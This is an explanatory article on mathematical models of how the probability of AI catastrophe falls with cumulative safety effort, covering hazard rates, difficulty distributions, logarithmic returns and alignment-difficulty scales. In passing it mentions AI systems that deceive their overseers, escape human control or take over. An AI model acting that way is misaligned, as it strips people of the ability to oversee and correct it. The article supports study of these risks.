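# Models of AI catastrophe probability as a function of cumulative safety effort

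## What does it mean to write AI risk as a function of safety effort?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the work of making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended, as well as studying what goes on inside AI models and testing them for dangerous behavior. Anyone who funds, directs or regulates this work must decide how much of it is enough. That depends on how far the probability of an AI catastrophe falls as the total work on safety grows, a relation that people rarely write down. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several mathematical forms for it, and the predicted effect of another million dollars or another hundred researchers can differ greatly from one form to another.

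### What counts as catastrophe, and what counts as effort

Definitions of catastrophe vary widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, and counted a harm as catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold near 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, and Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the difference in definition.

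Most models in this field concern existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines this as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines it as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Below, "catastrophe" means existential catastrophe unless a cited author uses a less severe definition.

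*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calculates the probability of an existential outcome by multiplying the chance of the milder catastrophe by the chance that an existential outcome goes with it, then adding the chance of an existential outcome without any such catastrophe, for instance through a gradual and permanent loss of power. With illustrative figures of 10%, 20% and 1%, the total is 3%. Simply scaling down the probability of the milder catastrophe would leave out the last term, which is a third of the total in this example.

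Effort is no easier to define. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, measures it in money, as a share of GDP. Others count researchers. Recent work on AI companies uses compute, the specialized chips and data centers on which AI runs. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that companies devote at least 25% of their compute to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts from a 5% share and notes that OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by 2023 to aligning superintelligent AI.

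Safety effort can be measured as a share of compute or as an amount, and the amount can grow while the share stays fixed. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share is twice as much compute after half a year. He assumes, however, that the pace of safety learning depends on the share rather than the amount. It is also hard to decide which research counts as safety effort. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability, which leaves a regulator little hope of separating the two cleanly.

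Whatever the unit, the models here mostly add effort up over time. *Cumulative safety effort*, written E, is all the work people have put into making AI safe up to a given date. The models treat it as a stock because knowledge lasts. A method for detecting deception in one model may still work on the next, so a month of research lowers the danger from every later system. Gan builds his model on this assumption and shows that his results depend on how well the knowledge transfers. Some knowledge may lose its value when AI systems change, and some safety spending adds nothing to the stock. For example, the compute a company uses to monitor a running model protects people only while the monitor is on. A single number E is therefore a simplification that suits research better than day-to-day precautions.

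### The risk curve and its slope

The *risk curve*, P(E), gives the probability of catastrophe at each level of cumulative effort. Two measures describe how it falls.

The *marginal value* of effort is how much one more unit lowers the probability of catastrophe, P(E). It equals the slope of the curve with its sign reversed, −P′(E). The *elasticity of risk* is the percentage by which risk falls when effort rises by one percent, or −E·P′(E)/P(E).

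Suppose 100 units of effort leave a 20% risk and 110 units leave 19%. The ten extra units remove one percentage point, so the marginal value is about 0.1 points per unit. Effort rises by 10% and risk falls by 5% of its former level, so the elasticity is about 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 up to 1,000 units, risk falls to 6.3%, and one more unit removes only about 0.003 points, roughly a thirtieth of the earlier amount. Because marginal value can fall this sharply while elasticity stays constant, a donor with a fixed sum to give needs to know the marginal value.

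People often don't state their beliefs in either form. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *expected ethical value of a career in ai safety*, one participant supposed that doubling all the effort so far would remove 5–10% of the risk. If the same holds for every doubling, the elasticity is between 0.07 and 0.15, and the curve is far flatter than the one in the example.

### One-time risks and hazard rates

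P(E) can sometimes be treated as the probability of a single event. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 10% risk from AI this century. He multiplied a chance of about 50% that we build something more intelligent than humanity by a 20% chance that we then lose control of the future. In this model, the danger lies in a single transition, and safety work counts if people finish it in time.

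Other dangers persist for as long as the technology exists. For these, modelers use a *hazard rate*, δ: the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. To get from a hazard rate to a probability, cut time into short intervals of length dt. The chance of getting through one interval is 1 − δ dt, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches

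S = exp(−∫δ dt),

where S is the *survival probability* and the integral, the cumulative hazard, adds up δ over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − S.

At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the cumulative hazard over a century is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so the probability of survival is S = exp(−0.1), or about 90%. Over a thousand years, S falls to about 37%. If the hazard never declines, S approaches zero, however small the hazard is. More generally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that civilization has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer.

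Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, which is larger than the probability of catastrophe because a catastrophe can happen only once. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, but the chance of catastrophe is 11%. The gap widens as the cumulative hazard grows. For example, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.

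That conversion matters when effort works by shrinking the hazard. Gan models a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. The policy lowers the risk from 75% to 51% in a more dangerous world, and from 25% to 14% in a safer one. Cumulative hazard falls by a little under half in both cases, but comparing the drops in probability, 24 points and 11 points, would make the policy seem about twice as effective in the more dangerous world.

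How much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard is an assumption in these models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that one year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units.

### From unknown difficulty to a risk curve

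Nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and this uncertainty is enough to produce a curve of risk as a function of effort. Let D, the *difficulty*, be the amount of effort at which the safety problem would be solved. D is fixed but unknown, so we can only assign probabilities to its possible values, which gives a *difficulty distribution*.

Start with the harshest assumption, that catastrophe follows exactly when the problem is still unsolved. At effort E the problem is unsolved if D is greater than E. Hence

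P(E) = Pr(D > E).

If the difficulty D were known, catastrophe would be certain until effort reached D and impossible from then on. Because D is uncertain, we average over its possible values, so risk falls gradually as effort increases. The marginal value of effort at E is the probability density of D at E. One more unit helps only if D is just above E, because the problem is already solved if D is lower, and one more unit is not enough if D is much higher.

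The assumption is too harsh in two ways. People might leave the problem unsolved and still escape, because they notice and hold back, or because the AI never gets the opportunity to do lasting damage. Call the chance of catastrophe given failure q. They might also solve the problem and meet catastrophe anyway, through deliberate misuse, say, or because some developer declines to use the solution. Call that remaining risk r. Then

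P(E) = q·Pr(D > E) + r·Pr(D ≤ E) = r + (q − r)·Pr(D > E).

The table works this through for an invented set of beliefs, with q = 50% and r = 2%.

| Effort, E | Chance the problem is still unsolved, Pr(D > E) | Risk of catastrophe, P(E) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 30.8% |
| 200 | 45% | 23.6% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 11.6% |

Increasing safety effort from 100 to 200 units raises the chance of a solution by 15 points but lowers the risk by only 7.2 points, because the formula multiplies every gain by q − r, here 0.48. Someone who is confident that a solution would come but doubts that failure would be fatal should value safety work less because of that doubt, as should someone who expects misuse to cause a catastrophe even if a solution is found.

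The formula also implies a minimum risk. If half of the last 20% represents the possibility that no amount of work would succeed, risk never drops below 2% + 0.48 × 10%, or 6.8%. This minimum is *irreducible risk* in the sense that increasing E cannot lower it.

A weakness of the derivation is that it holds q and r constant, but some safety work changes them directly. For example, better monitoring of a misaligned system lowers q without bringing a solution closer. If much of the effort is of this kind, the difficulty distribution alone understates how much effort reduces risk.

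### Why a probability of doom says nothing about the slope

People in the field often give a single number for p(doom), their personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating it, and that each figure combines one person's views on timelines, the difficulty of alignment, governance and much else. Each figure also depends on how much safety effort that person expects, which usually goes unstated, so it is one point on the curve of risk as a function of safety effort.

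Two people can both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 20% but disagree about how much safety effort would change it. One thinks the outcome depends on politics that safety research cannot affect, so her curve of risk against effort is flat. The other thinks that doubling the effort would halve the risk, reducing it by ten percentage points.

Ord's estimates show how much an unstated assumption about effort can matter. His figure of one in six, which covers all existential risks this century and not only AI, is in his words "not a business as usual estimate". It already includes the response he expects from humanity, so it is not the risk at today's level of effort. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the risk is about one in three if people carry on mostly ignoring it, and that if we "really got our act together" we could remove nearly all of it. Together, the three estimates imply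 that risk falls steeply as effort increases.

More recent estimates also give different risks for different scenarios. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under strong international cooperation with a decade for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. The AI Futures Project gives example figures of 75% for development at full speed and about 40% under a regime in which outside assessors cap each company's risk. In both comparisons, the safer scenarios also have slower development and more cooperative governments, so the difference in risk cannot be attributed entirely to safety research.

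Saeri and colleagues came closer to asking experts for a slope by having them rate each risk twice, once under business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address it. With those efforts, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by 8 points to 9% for AI misalignment and by 10 points to 12% for dangerous capabilities. But the researchers deliberately left the size of the efforts unspecified because they feared that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would anchor the answers. The survey therefore can't be used to calculate how much the risk falls per unit of effort.

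Changes in one person's p(doom) over the years also tell us little about how risk depends on safety effort. The estimate may drop because researchers have done more safety work, which is movement along the curve, or because the problem has turned out to be easier than it looked, which lowers the whole curve.

### Families of curve

An early proposal from the Global Priorities Project aimed to model the marginal cost-effectiveness of extra resources in AI safety, with diminishing returns. Many different curves have diminishing returns, and some of the curves now in use don't have them at every level of effort.

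| Family | How risk responds to effort | Where one more unit counts most |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | Each doubling of E removes the same number of percentage points | Early, while E is small |
| Difficulty distribution | P(E) follows the chance that D exceeds E | Where D is most likely to lie |
| Threshold model | Nothing changes until E reaches a critical amount | At the critical amount |
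| Logistic curve | Risk falls slowly, then fast, then slowly again | Where success and failure are equally likely |
| Exponential decay to a floor | Each unit removes the same fraction of the removable risk | At the start |
| Hazard rate in a growing economy | Safety spending lowers δ while growth may raise it | Depends on which of the two grows faster |
| Requirement that rises with capability | The effort needed to hold risk steady grows with AI capability, K | Where effort lags behind capability |

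Modelers often choose the function for convenience. The forum discussion of careers in AI safety used exponential decay to value one additional researcher, and set the rate from a guess about what would happen if the field were half its size. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which belongs nearer the bottom of the table, models two firms that pause while their AI is not too far above a safety threshold and race once it is well past.

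The first five families are closely related. If we ignore the floor, any curve that falls from certain catastrophe to certain safety is also a probability distribution over the difficulty D. A sharp threshold means that D is known exactly, exponential decay means that D follows an exponential distribution, and logarithmic returns mean that belief is spread evenly over the possible orders of magnitude of D. Objecting to one of these curves therefore means disagreeing about how likely each level of difficulty is. A distribution over D is not enough for the last two families, because time and capability change the risk even when E is constant.

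## How much does extra work help when nobody knows how hard the problem is?

Giving every child a laptop would be expensive, but a planner could estimate the cost. People don't know even the order of magnitude of the work needed to build an economical fusion reactor, and making advanced AI safe looks more like the fusion problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a way to value extra work on such problems in a series of posts in 2014. He starts from the same assumption as the derivation above, that the problem has a fixed but unknown difficulty D.

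### Every order of magnitude equally likely

If we know nothing about the scale of the problem, D is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 units of effort as between 1,000 and 10,000. Let x be the smallest plausible difficulty and y the largest, and spread belief evenly over the logarithm of D between them. This is a *log-uniform* distribution. The chance that effort E is enough equals the share of the interval from ln x to ln y that lies below ln E:

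Pr(D ≤ E) = ln(E/x) / ln(y/x).

Doubling E adds ln 2 to the top of this fraction whether E was 200 or 20,000, so every doubling adds the same number of percentage points. The value of one more unit of effort is the slope of the formula, 1/(E ln(y/x)), which halves each time E doubles.

Someone who has already spent E without success knows that D exceeds E. Before the work began, the probability of that was ln(y/E)/ln(y/x). Dividing the slope by it gives the chance that the next unit succeeds, given failure so far:

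1 / (E ln(y/E)).

The table uses an invented case in which D lies between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years.

| Researcher-years so far, E | Chance of success by then | Value of the next year, judged before work starts | Value of the next year after failure so far | Chance that the next doubling succeeds after failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.014 points | 0.022 points | 15% |
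| 5,000 | 57% | 0.003 points | 0.007 points | 23% |
| 20,000 | 77% | 0.0007 points | 0.003 points | 43% |
| 50,000 | 90% | 0.0003 points | 0.003 points | 100% |

At 5,000 researcher-years, the chance of success is 57%, each doubling of effort adds ten percentage points, and the next researcher-year adds about 0.003 points. If those 5,000 years have produced no solution, the next one adds more than twice as much, because the lower figure also counts cases in which the problem was already solved. Multiplying either figure by q − r, the amount by which a solution lowers the probability of catastrophe, gives the reduction in risk. With the earlier values of q = 50% and r = 2%, each doubling lowers the risk by 4.8 points.

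The last row shows the model's weakness: after 50,000 years of failed work, it implies that the next 50,000 are certain to succeed. Anyone in that position would conclude that they had set y too low. At smaller totals, the choice of y matters surprisingly little. After 5,000 fruitless years, raising y from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the value of the next year from 0.007 to 0.003 points. The lower limit x has no effect once work has passed it.

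Cotton-Barratt meant the log-uniform distribution as an approximation. Real beliefs probably form a hump with thin tails on the logarithmic scale, and the log-uniform distribution matches the middle of that hump to within a factor of about two. His rule of thumb for using it is that no tenfold range should contain more than 30% of the probability. The invented case narrowly fails because each of its three tenfold ranges contains a third.

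The formula also doesn't account for what other people will do. In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt argues that the value of extra work depends on what would happen without it. *Estimating the cost effectiveness of research*, an overview of the series, notes that someone will probably solve a solvable problem eventually. A safety problem, however, has to be solved before the danger arrives. Suppose the field has spent 5,000 researcher-years without success and will reach 20,000 by the time dangerous AI arrives. One extra year now would then matter only if D is just above 20,000. The chance of that is 1/(20,000 × ln 20), or about 0.0017 percentage points, which is a quarter of the table's figure for the next year.

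### Dropping the upper limit

A *Pareto distribution* needs no largest difficulty. It makes the chance that the problem is still unsolved a power of effort:

Pr(D > E) = (x/E)^α for E above x.

Under the Pareto distribution, the next unit of effort has an α/E chance of solving the problem if all earlier effort has failed, which we get as before by dividing the slope by the probability of failure so far. The log-uniform formula has 1/ln(y/E) in place of α, and that term rises as E approaches y. With Pareto beliefs, each doubling of effort has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^−α, if all the earlier ones failed. The exponent α is also the elasticity of the probability that the problem is still unsolved, so the risk curve has constant elasticity when r is zero.

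The two distributions can give the same value for the next researcher-year but different chances of success over longer efforts. In the invented case, they match at 5,000 researcher-years if the Pareto distribution's α is about one third. The log-uniform distribution then implies a certain solution by 100,000 researcher-years, while the Pareto distribution still leaves a 37% chance of failure at that point and a 17% chance at a million.

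Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used the Pareto distribution for a different quantity, the time until researchers can see a clear path to artificial general intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New Paper*, compares that moment to a plane starting to taxi to the runway. Fallenstein and Mennen justify the distribution partly by dimensional analysis. If nothing sets a natural scale, the answer can depend only on ratios, and a power law has that property. They also appeal to stable distributions, many of which have power-law tails.

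Their remaining argument extends Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. Suppose success arrives at a constant but unknown rate λ per unit of effort. If we knew λ, the chance of failing up to E would be exp(−λE). Averaging this over a gamma distribution for λ, with shape α and rate β, gives

Pr(D > E) = (β/(β + E))^α,

which is almost exactly a Pareto curve once E is much larger than β. The expected rate falls as failures accumulate because they make the low values of λ more credible. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy later used a step-by-step relative of this model to forecast AGI. It put distributions over the researcher time and computing power that AGI would require, and updated them on the failure to build it by the end of 2020.

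You also get a Pareto distribution if you assume that the work remaining is proportional to the work done. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the power law from a similar assumption about technologies, that their expected remaining life grows in proportion to their age. After effort E, the expected remaining work is E/(α − 1) if α exceeds 1. If α is 2, a problem that has already taken 5,000 researcher-years should take another 5,000 on average. If α is one third, the average is infinite and the median total is eight times the work done so far.

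Choosing α is hard because no a priori argument fixes it, and an estimate would have to come from a broad class of problems that people have already solved. An upper limit for D is easier to think about. For any α, a Pareto distribution puts more weight on early success than a normal distribution with the same median, so MIRI concluded that short-term strategies deserve more emphasis.

### Allowing for an impossible problem

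Both distributions imply that enough work will solve the problem. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that no amount of work solves it, and spread the other 80% log-uniformly between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years. Every earlier gain shrinks by a fifth. 5,000 researcher-years give a 45% chance of success, and each doubling adds eight percentage points.

Failure then raises both the probability that the problem is impossible and the chance that the next doubling succeeds. After 5,000 fruitless years, the first has risen from 20% to 37% and the second from 8% to 15%. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) analyzes the same pattern with a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk and is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped to 67%,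 but the chance that it is in the next drawer has grown from 10% to 17%. After seven, both chances are 33%.

Each doubling of effort is like opening a drawer, except that each drawer takes twice as long to open as the one before it. So although the chance of success per doubling grows, the value of an extra researcher-year falls, from about 0.12 percentage points at the very start to 0.004 at 5,000 researcher-years. Because of the 20%, with q and r at their earlier values, no amount of effort can bring the probability of catastrophe below 11.6%.

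### From one problem to a field of many

The curve for a single problem describes beliefs about solving it, since the solution itself arrives all at once. Cotton-Barratt argues that actual results across a whole field should also grow logarithmically, at least through the middle of the field's life. He calls this the *law of logarithmic returns*.

He assumes that a field contains many separate problems whose difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. He also assumes that solving a harder problem brings no more benefit on average, and that no single discovery brings far more than the others. Each band of difficulty, such as 100 to 200 or 200 to 400, then holds about the same number of problems and the same total benefit, but solving all the problems in a band takes twice as much effort as in the band below it. Researchers who start with the easiest problems therefore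 gain about the same benefit each time they double their total effort.

This argument doesn't require researchers to know which problems are easy. If they knew how much effort each problem would take and how much benefit it would bring, they would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of effort. That ratio also ranges over several orders of magnitude, so returns are again roughly logarithmic. Researchers who knew nothing might work on all the problems at once. Cotton-Barratt simulated this with 100 problems of equal benefit, each 5% harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of total effort, the marginal return fell by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 for logarithmic returns, because the field was running out of problems and each remaining one received more attention. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He doubts that many real fields run out of problems,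 because new work usually raises new questions.

Whether AI safety resembles such a field depends on how its parts combine. The law could hold if each advance removes a separate part of the risk, for example if one helps to detect deception and another makes oversight easier. It fails if a system is safe only when every part works.

### Drugs, experience curves and proofs

In most of the fields that people cite as evidence, effort has grown exponentially. Cumulative effort therefore doubles at regular intervals, so under the law each field should produce a constant number of results per year, even as more people join it.

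Drug development comes close. The Incidental Economist's *Are scientific advances getting harder to achieve?* discusses work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that US regulators approved roughly the same number of new molecular entities each year while the number of researchers multiplied. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Productivity has recovered modestly since, partly because companies have turned to rarer diseases.

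Medical Xpress' *Return on investment slipping in biomedical research, study says* (2015) gives figures that fit a logarithm less well. Since 1965, the number of scientists had grown more than ninefold and the budget of the National Institutes of Health fourfold, while drug approvals had slightly more than doubled. This matches a power law in which output grows roughly as effort to the power of 0.3 to 0.5, a better return than a logarithm gives. Costs per drug can also rise because regulators demand larger trials, even if easy discoveries are not running out.

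Experience curves come from manufacturing. Under Wright's law, which Wright observed in airplane production in 1936, unit cost falls by the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative output (*Wright meets Markowitz*, 2017). At 20% per doubling, ten doublings cut the cost to about 11% of the original. Progress is logarithmic in cumulative output only if we measure it by the logarithm of cost. If the probability of catastrophe behaved like a unit cost, it would fall by a constant fraction with each doubling of cumulative safety effort, which is the Pareto curve.

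It is also unclear whether experience causes the savings. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when output grows along a smooth exponential, as it usually does, Wright's law gives nearly the same forecasts as a model in which costs fall with time alone. Telling the two apart would require data from industries whose growth fluctuates a lot.

Mathematics looks like the cleanest test, since a conjecture either has a proof or doesn't. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of which mathematicians had settled. A constant 1% chance of resolution per year fitted the data about as well as anything else. Supporters of the law of logarithmic returns reason that mathematicians resolve a steady share of conjectures each year while their own number grows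 exponentially, so returns must be roughly logarithmic.

The same data undercut this reading. The rate of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, slightly faster than world population, which Hisano and Sornette use as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. Effort per conjecture may therefore have stayed about the same, in which case a constant chance of proof is not evidence of diminishing returns. The cumulative number of solved conjectures also grew by about 3.5% a year between 1850 and 2000, whereas logarithmic returns would make it grow linearly. Hisano and Sornette warn that the list omits many conjectures that were solved quickly, and that they had too little data to tell one distribution from another.

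The broadest evidence comes from *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed citations among 213 million publications and 7.6 million patents. Publications grew exponentially, but the paper's index of knowledge grew in a nearly straight line, as the law predicts. However, the index is a difference between two entropies of the citation network, and the entropy of a distribution over N papers can't exceed the logarithm of N. The index can therefore hardly grow faster than the logarithm of the number of papers, whatever happens to knowledge.

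Kang and colleagues also looked at 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long proofs took. That sample leaves out every conjecture still open. Both mathematical datasets end before 2026, when AI systems proved several famous conjectures, so they cannot show how effort affects proofs now that much of it is computation.

Overall, the evidence supports steeply diminishing returns in mature fields. It doesn't single out the logarithm over a power law with a small exponent.

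### How much can problems differ in tractability?

Thomas Kwa used logarithmic returns to set a limit on how much problems can differ in *tractability*, the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Effective altruists often compare causes by tractability, importance and neglectedness, and people sometimes suppose that one cause is a hundred times less tractable than another. Kwa's baseline is a problem for which each doubling of resources has a 10% chance of success, as in the invented case above.

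A problem ten times less tractable than the baseline would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach that 10%. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in principle are more tractable than this. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and few important problems that easy remain unsolved. The tractability of most problems worth considering should therefore be within a factor of ten of the baseline, and so within a factor of 100 of one another.

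The limit is useful because it shows where a skeptic needs a specific reason. Someone who thinks that doubling all safety work would make only a 0.1% difference must also believe, for example, that the problem is probably impossible or that nobody has a plan of attack. Kwa allows for both, and illustrates the second with the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because it had no way to attack them. The limit also doesn't apply to two problems for which we know roughly how much work is necessary.

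### Where logarithmic returns break down

Knowledge of the task can rule out low values of D. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could deliver doses to billions of people. Suppose a task needs 1,000 units of routine work plus an unknown amount distributed log-uniformly between 1 and 10,000 units. The first 1,000 units then give no chance of success, and the next 100 give a 50% chance.

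A slow but certain method has the opposite effect. Suppose D would otherwise be log-uniform between 100 and 10 million, but a laborious procedure is sure to work once effort reaches 100,000. The probability of success rises logarithmically to 60% just before that point, then jumps to 100% when the procedure finishes. A unit of effort just before the end is therefore worth far more than it would be on the logarithmic curve.

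Visible progress can mislead if one part of the problem needs nearly all the work. If a project has five parts that need 10, 20, 40, 80 and 5,000 units of work, a team that has finished the first four has done 3% of the total. If every part is necessary, solving the easy parts brings no benefit by itself, so the law for whole fields doesn't apply.

Researchers can often tell that they are nowhere near a solution. They may put the chance that the next day of work succeeds at practically zero, while both distributions give it some chance. This difference matters less if an extra year of work today counts only by adding to the total that the field reaches later, because what matters then is how likely the difficulty D is to lie near that later total.

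Returns to effort also depend on the structure of the search. Suppose a planner explores a tree of options in which every choice opens b further choices. Reaching depth d means examining about b^d options, so depth grows with the logarithm of effort. If each level brings the same gain, returns grow logarithmically too. Better judgment about which branches to skip reduces b. Cutting b from ten to three roughly doubles the gain from each doubling of effort, but returns remain logarithmic.

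Returns grow faster than the logarithm of effort if deeper levels are worth enough more. For example, with four branches at each choice and gains that double at each level, results grow as the square root of effort. With blind sampling, returns grow more slowly than the logarithm. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it.

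A probability cannot fall logarithmically forever. If each doubling of effort removes ten percentage points, ten doublings would reduce even a 100% risk to zero. Belief also cannot be log-uniform over all possible difficulties, because equal shares of probability across infinitely many doublings would add up to more than 100%. A logarithmic risk curve can therefore describe only the middle range of D, and a forecast that extends it through many further doublings depends almost entirely on where that range ends.

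### When failure may mean a bad approach

In all these models, a unit of effort has the same effect wherever researchers direct it. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026), researchers choose among approaches. Finding a new approach requires resources, and each one has a fixed chance of being sound. A sound approach succeeds at a constant rate, which is high if the problem is easy and low if it is hard, while an unsound one never succeeds. After a failure, researchers can't tell whether the approach was unsound or the problem is hard.

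If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to give each approach a fixed amount of effort and then drop it for good. If the difficulty is unknown, the solver should return to approaches it has dropped, because the failure of a second approach makes it more likely that the problem is hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against the first approach. In one of Wu's examples, the solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then divides its effort between the two until 2.25 before it looks for a third.

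The shift in belief can be small. In another of Wu's examples, half of all approaches are sound and the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy. After one fruitless unit of effort on the first approach, that approach has a 20.1% chance of being sound. A fruitless unit on the second approach raises that chance to 20.8%, and by then the probability that the problem is hard has reached 59%.

Wu's model also suggests that steeply diminishing returns can come from uncertainty about how hard the problem is. If the difficulty is known and new approaches never run out, each one has the same chance of working, so the probability of failure declines exponentially with effort. If the difficulty is unknown, the probability of failure is an average of fast and slow exponential declines, so it falls quickly at first and then has a long tail. Averaging over a whole range of rates can produce the Pareto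 curve, as in the derivation from Laplace's rule.

If "hard" means impossible, Wu's solver eventually stops looking for new approaches and works only on the ones it has. In Benkert and Letina's *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024), by contrast, a rational searcher who starts never stops, but searches less and less intensively as the cheap projects run out. Their model assumes that at most one project can succeed, that some projects cost far more than others, and that there may be no solution.

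The models differ in what a failure implies for untried approaches. Benkert and Letina assume that one approach among many will work, so ruling one out makes each of the others more likely to be the right one. Wu treats approaches as independent, so when the problem might be impossible, a failure lowers the odds for all of them. A funder deciding whether to continue a safety program after years without a solution needs to judge which model fits. Benkert and Letina warn that an outsider may end the kind of search they describe too early.

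## How hard do researchers think alignment is?

The log-uniform distribution suits people who have no idea how much work a problem needs. Alignment researchers have opinions about how much work alignment needs, and since 2023 they have often expressed them as a position, or a spread of positions, on a scale of difficulty.

### From trivial to impossible

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew the best-known scale of alignment difficulty in 2023. It runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP to "impossible". (P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) His chart sketches a range of views along this scale, including one labeled "Anthropic". Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, describes the difficulty distribution in words: safety research deals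 with easy scenarios first, then harder ones, and each scenario it covers adds to the chance of a good outcome.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the same range into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, methods that existed in 2023, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are mostly sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so nobody should build one. Anthropic expects its safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenario.

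Research could still be useful in the pessimistic scenario, because repeated failure would be evidence that the problem has no solution and might persuade governments to stop AI development. Stopping would lower q, the chance that an unsolved problem leads to catastrophe, and the chance of a solution would remain zero. But Anthropic warns that a pessimistic world may look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists.

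Olah doesn't attach numbers to his labels. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) gives some, mostly rough estimates that the writer asked language models to produce.

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Solving P versus NP, including work still to come | 6,000–60,000 |
| All rocketry leading up to and including Apollo | about 3.5 million |
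| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600–27,000 |

The post's central estimate is that 10,000 person-years have gone into alignment so far, and its writer guesses that the work is 10–20% done. This implies a difficulty D of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, or 18,000 to 270,000 using the full range of estimates for past work. Comparing alignment with the history of other fields gives a similar answer. After 10,000 person-years, steam engine safety was nearly finished, while rocketry was only at its 1950 level. To the writer, alignment seems to be somewhere between the two.

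Olah places P versus NP closer to "impossible" than Apollo, although solving it may take a hundredth of the labor. That figure is close to a pure guess. Beyond Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem depends on a new idea that money and staff can't reliably produce. We therefore can't convert the right-hand side of the chart into a risk curve with effort on its horizontal axis.

People also interpret the labels differently. A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* takes the steam engine label to mean that today's training and testing methods, or equally simple ones, will keep working up to superintelligence. That interpretation concerns which methods work and gives little indication of how many people it takes to apply them.

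### Ten levels of difficulty

Martin's scale defines each level by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, rather than by a historical analogy. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to cause very large changes in the world.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding clearly bad goals and instructions |
| 2–3 | Careful human feedback, then feedback that AI helps to generate |
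| 4–5 | Methods that extend human oversight to tasks people can't judge unaided, then the same with AI doing some of the research |
| 6 | Oversight that also looks inside the model for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments come too late |
| 9 | Abandoning deep learning for a new kind of AI |
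| 10 | Nothing |

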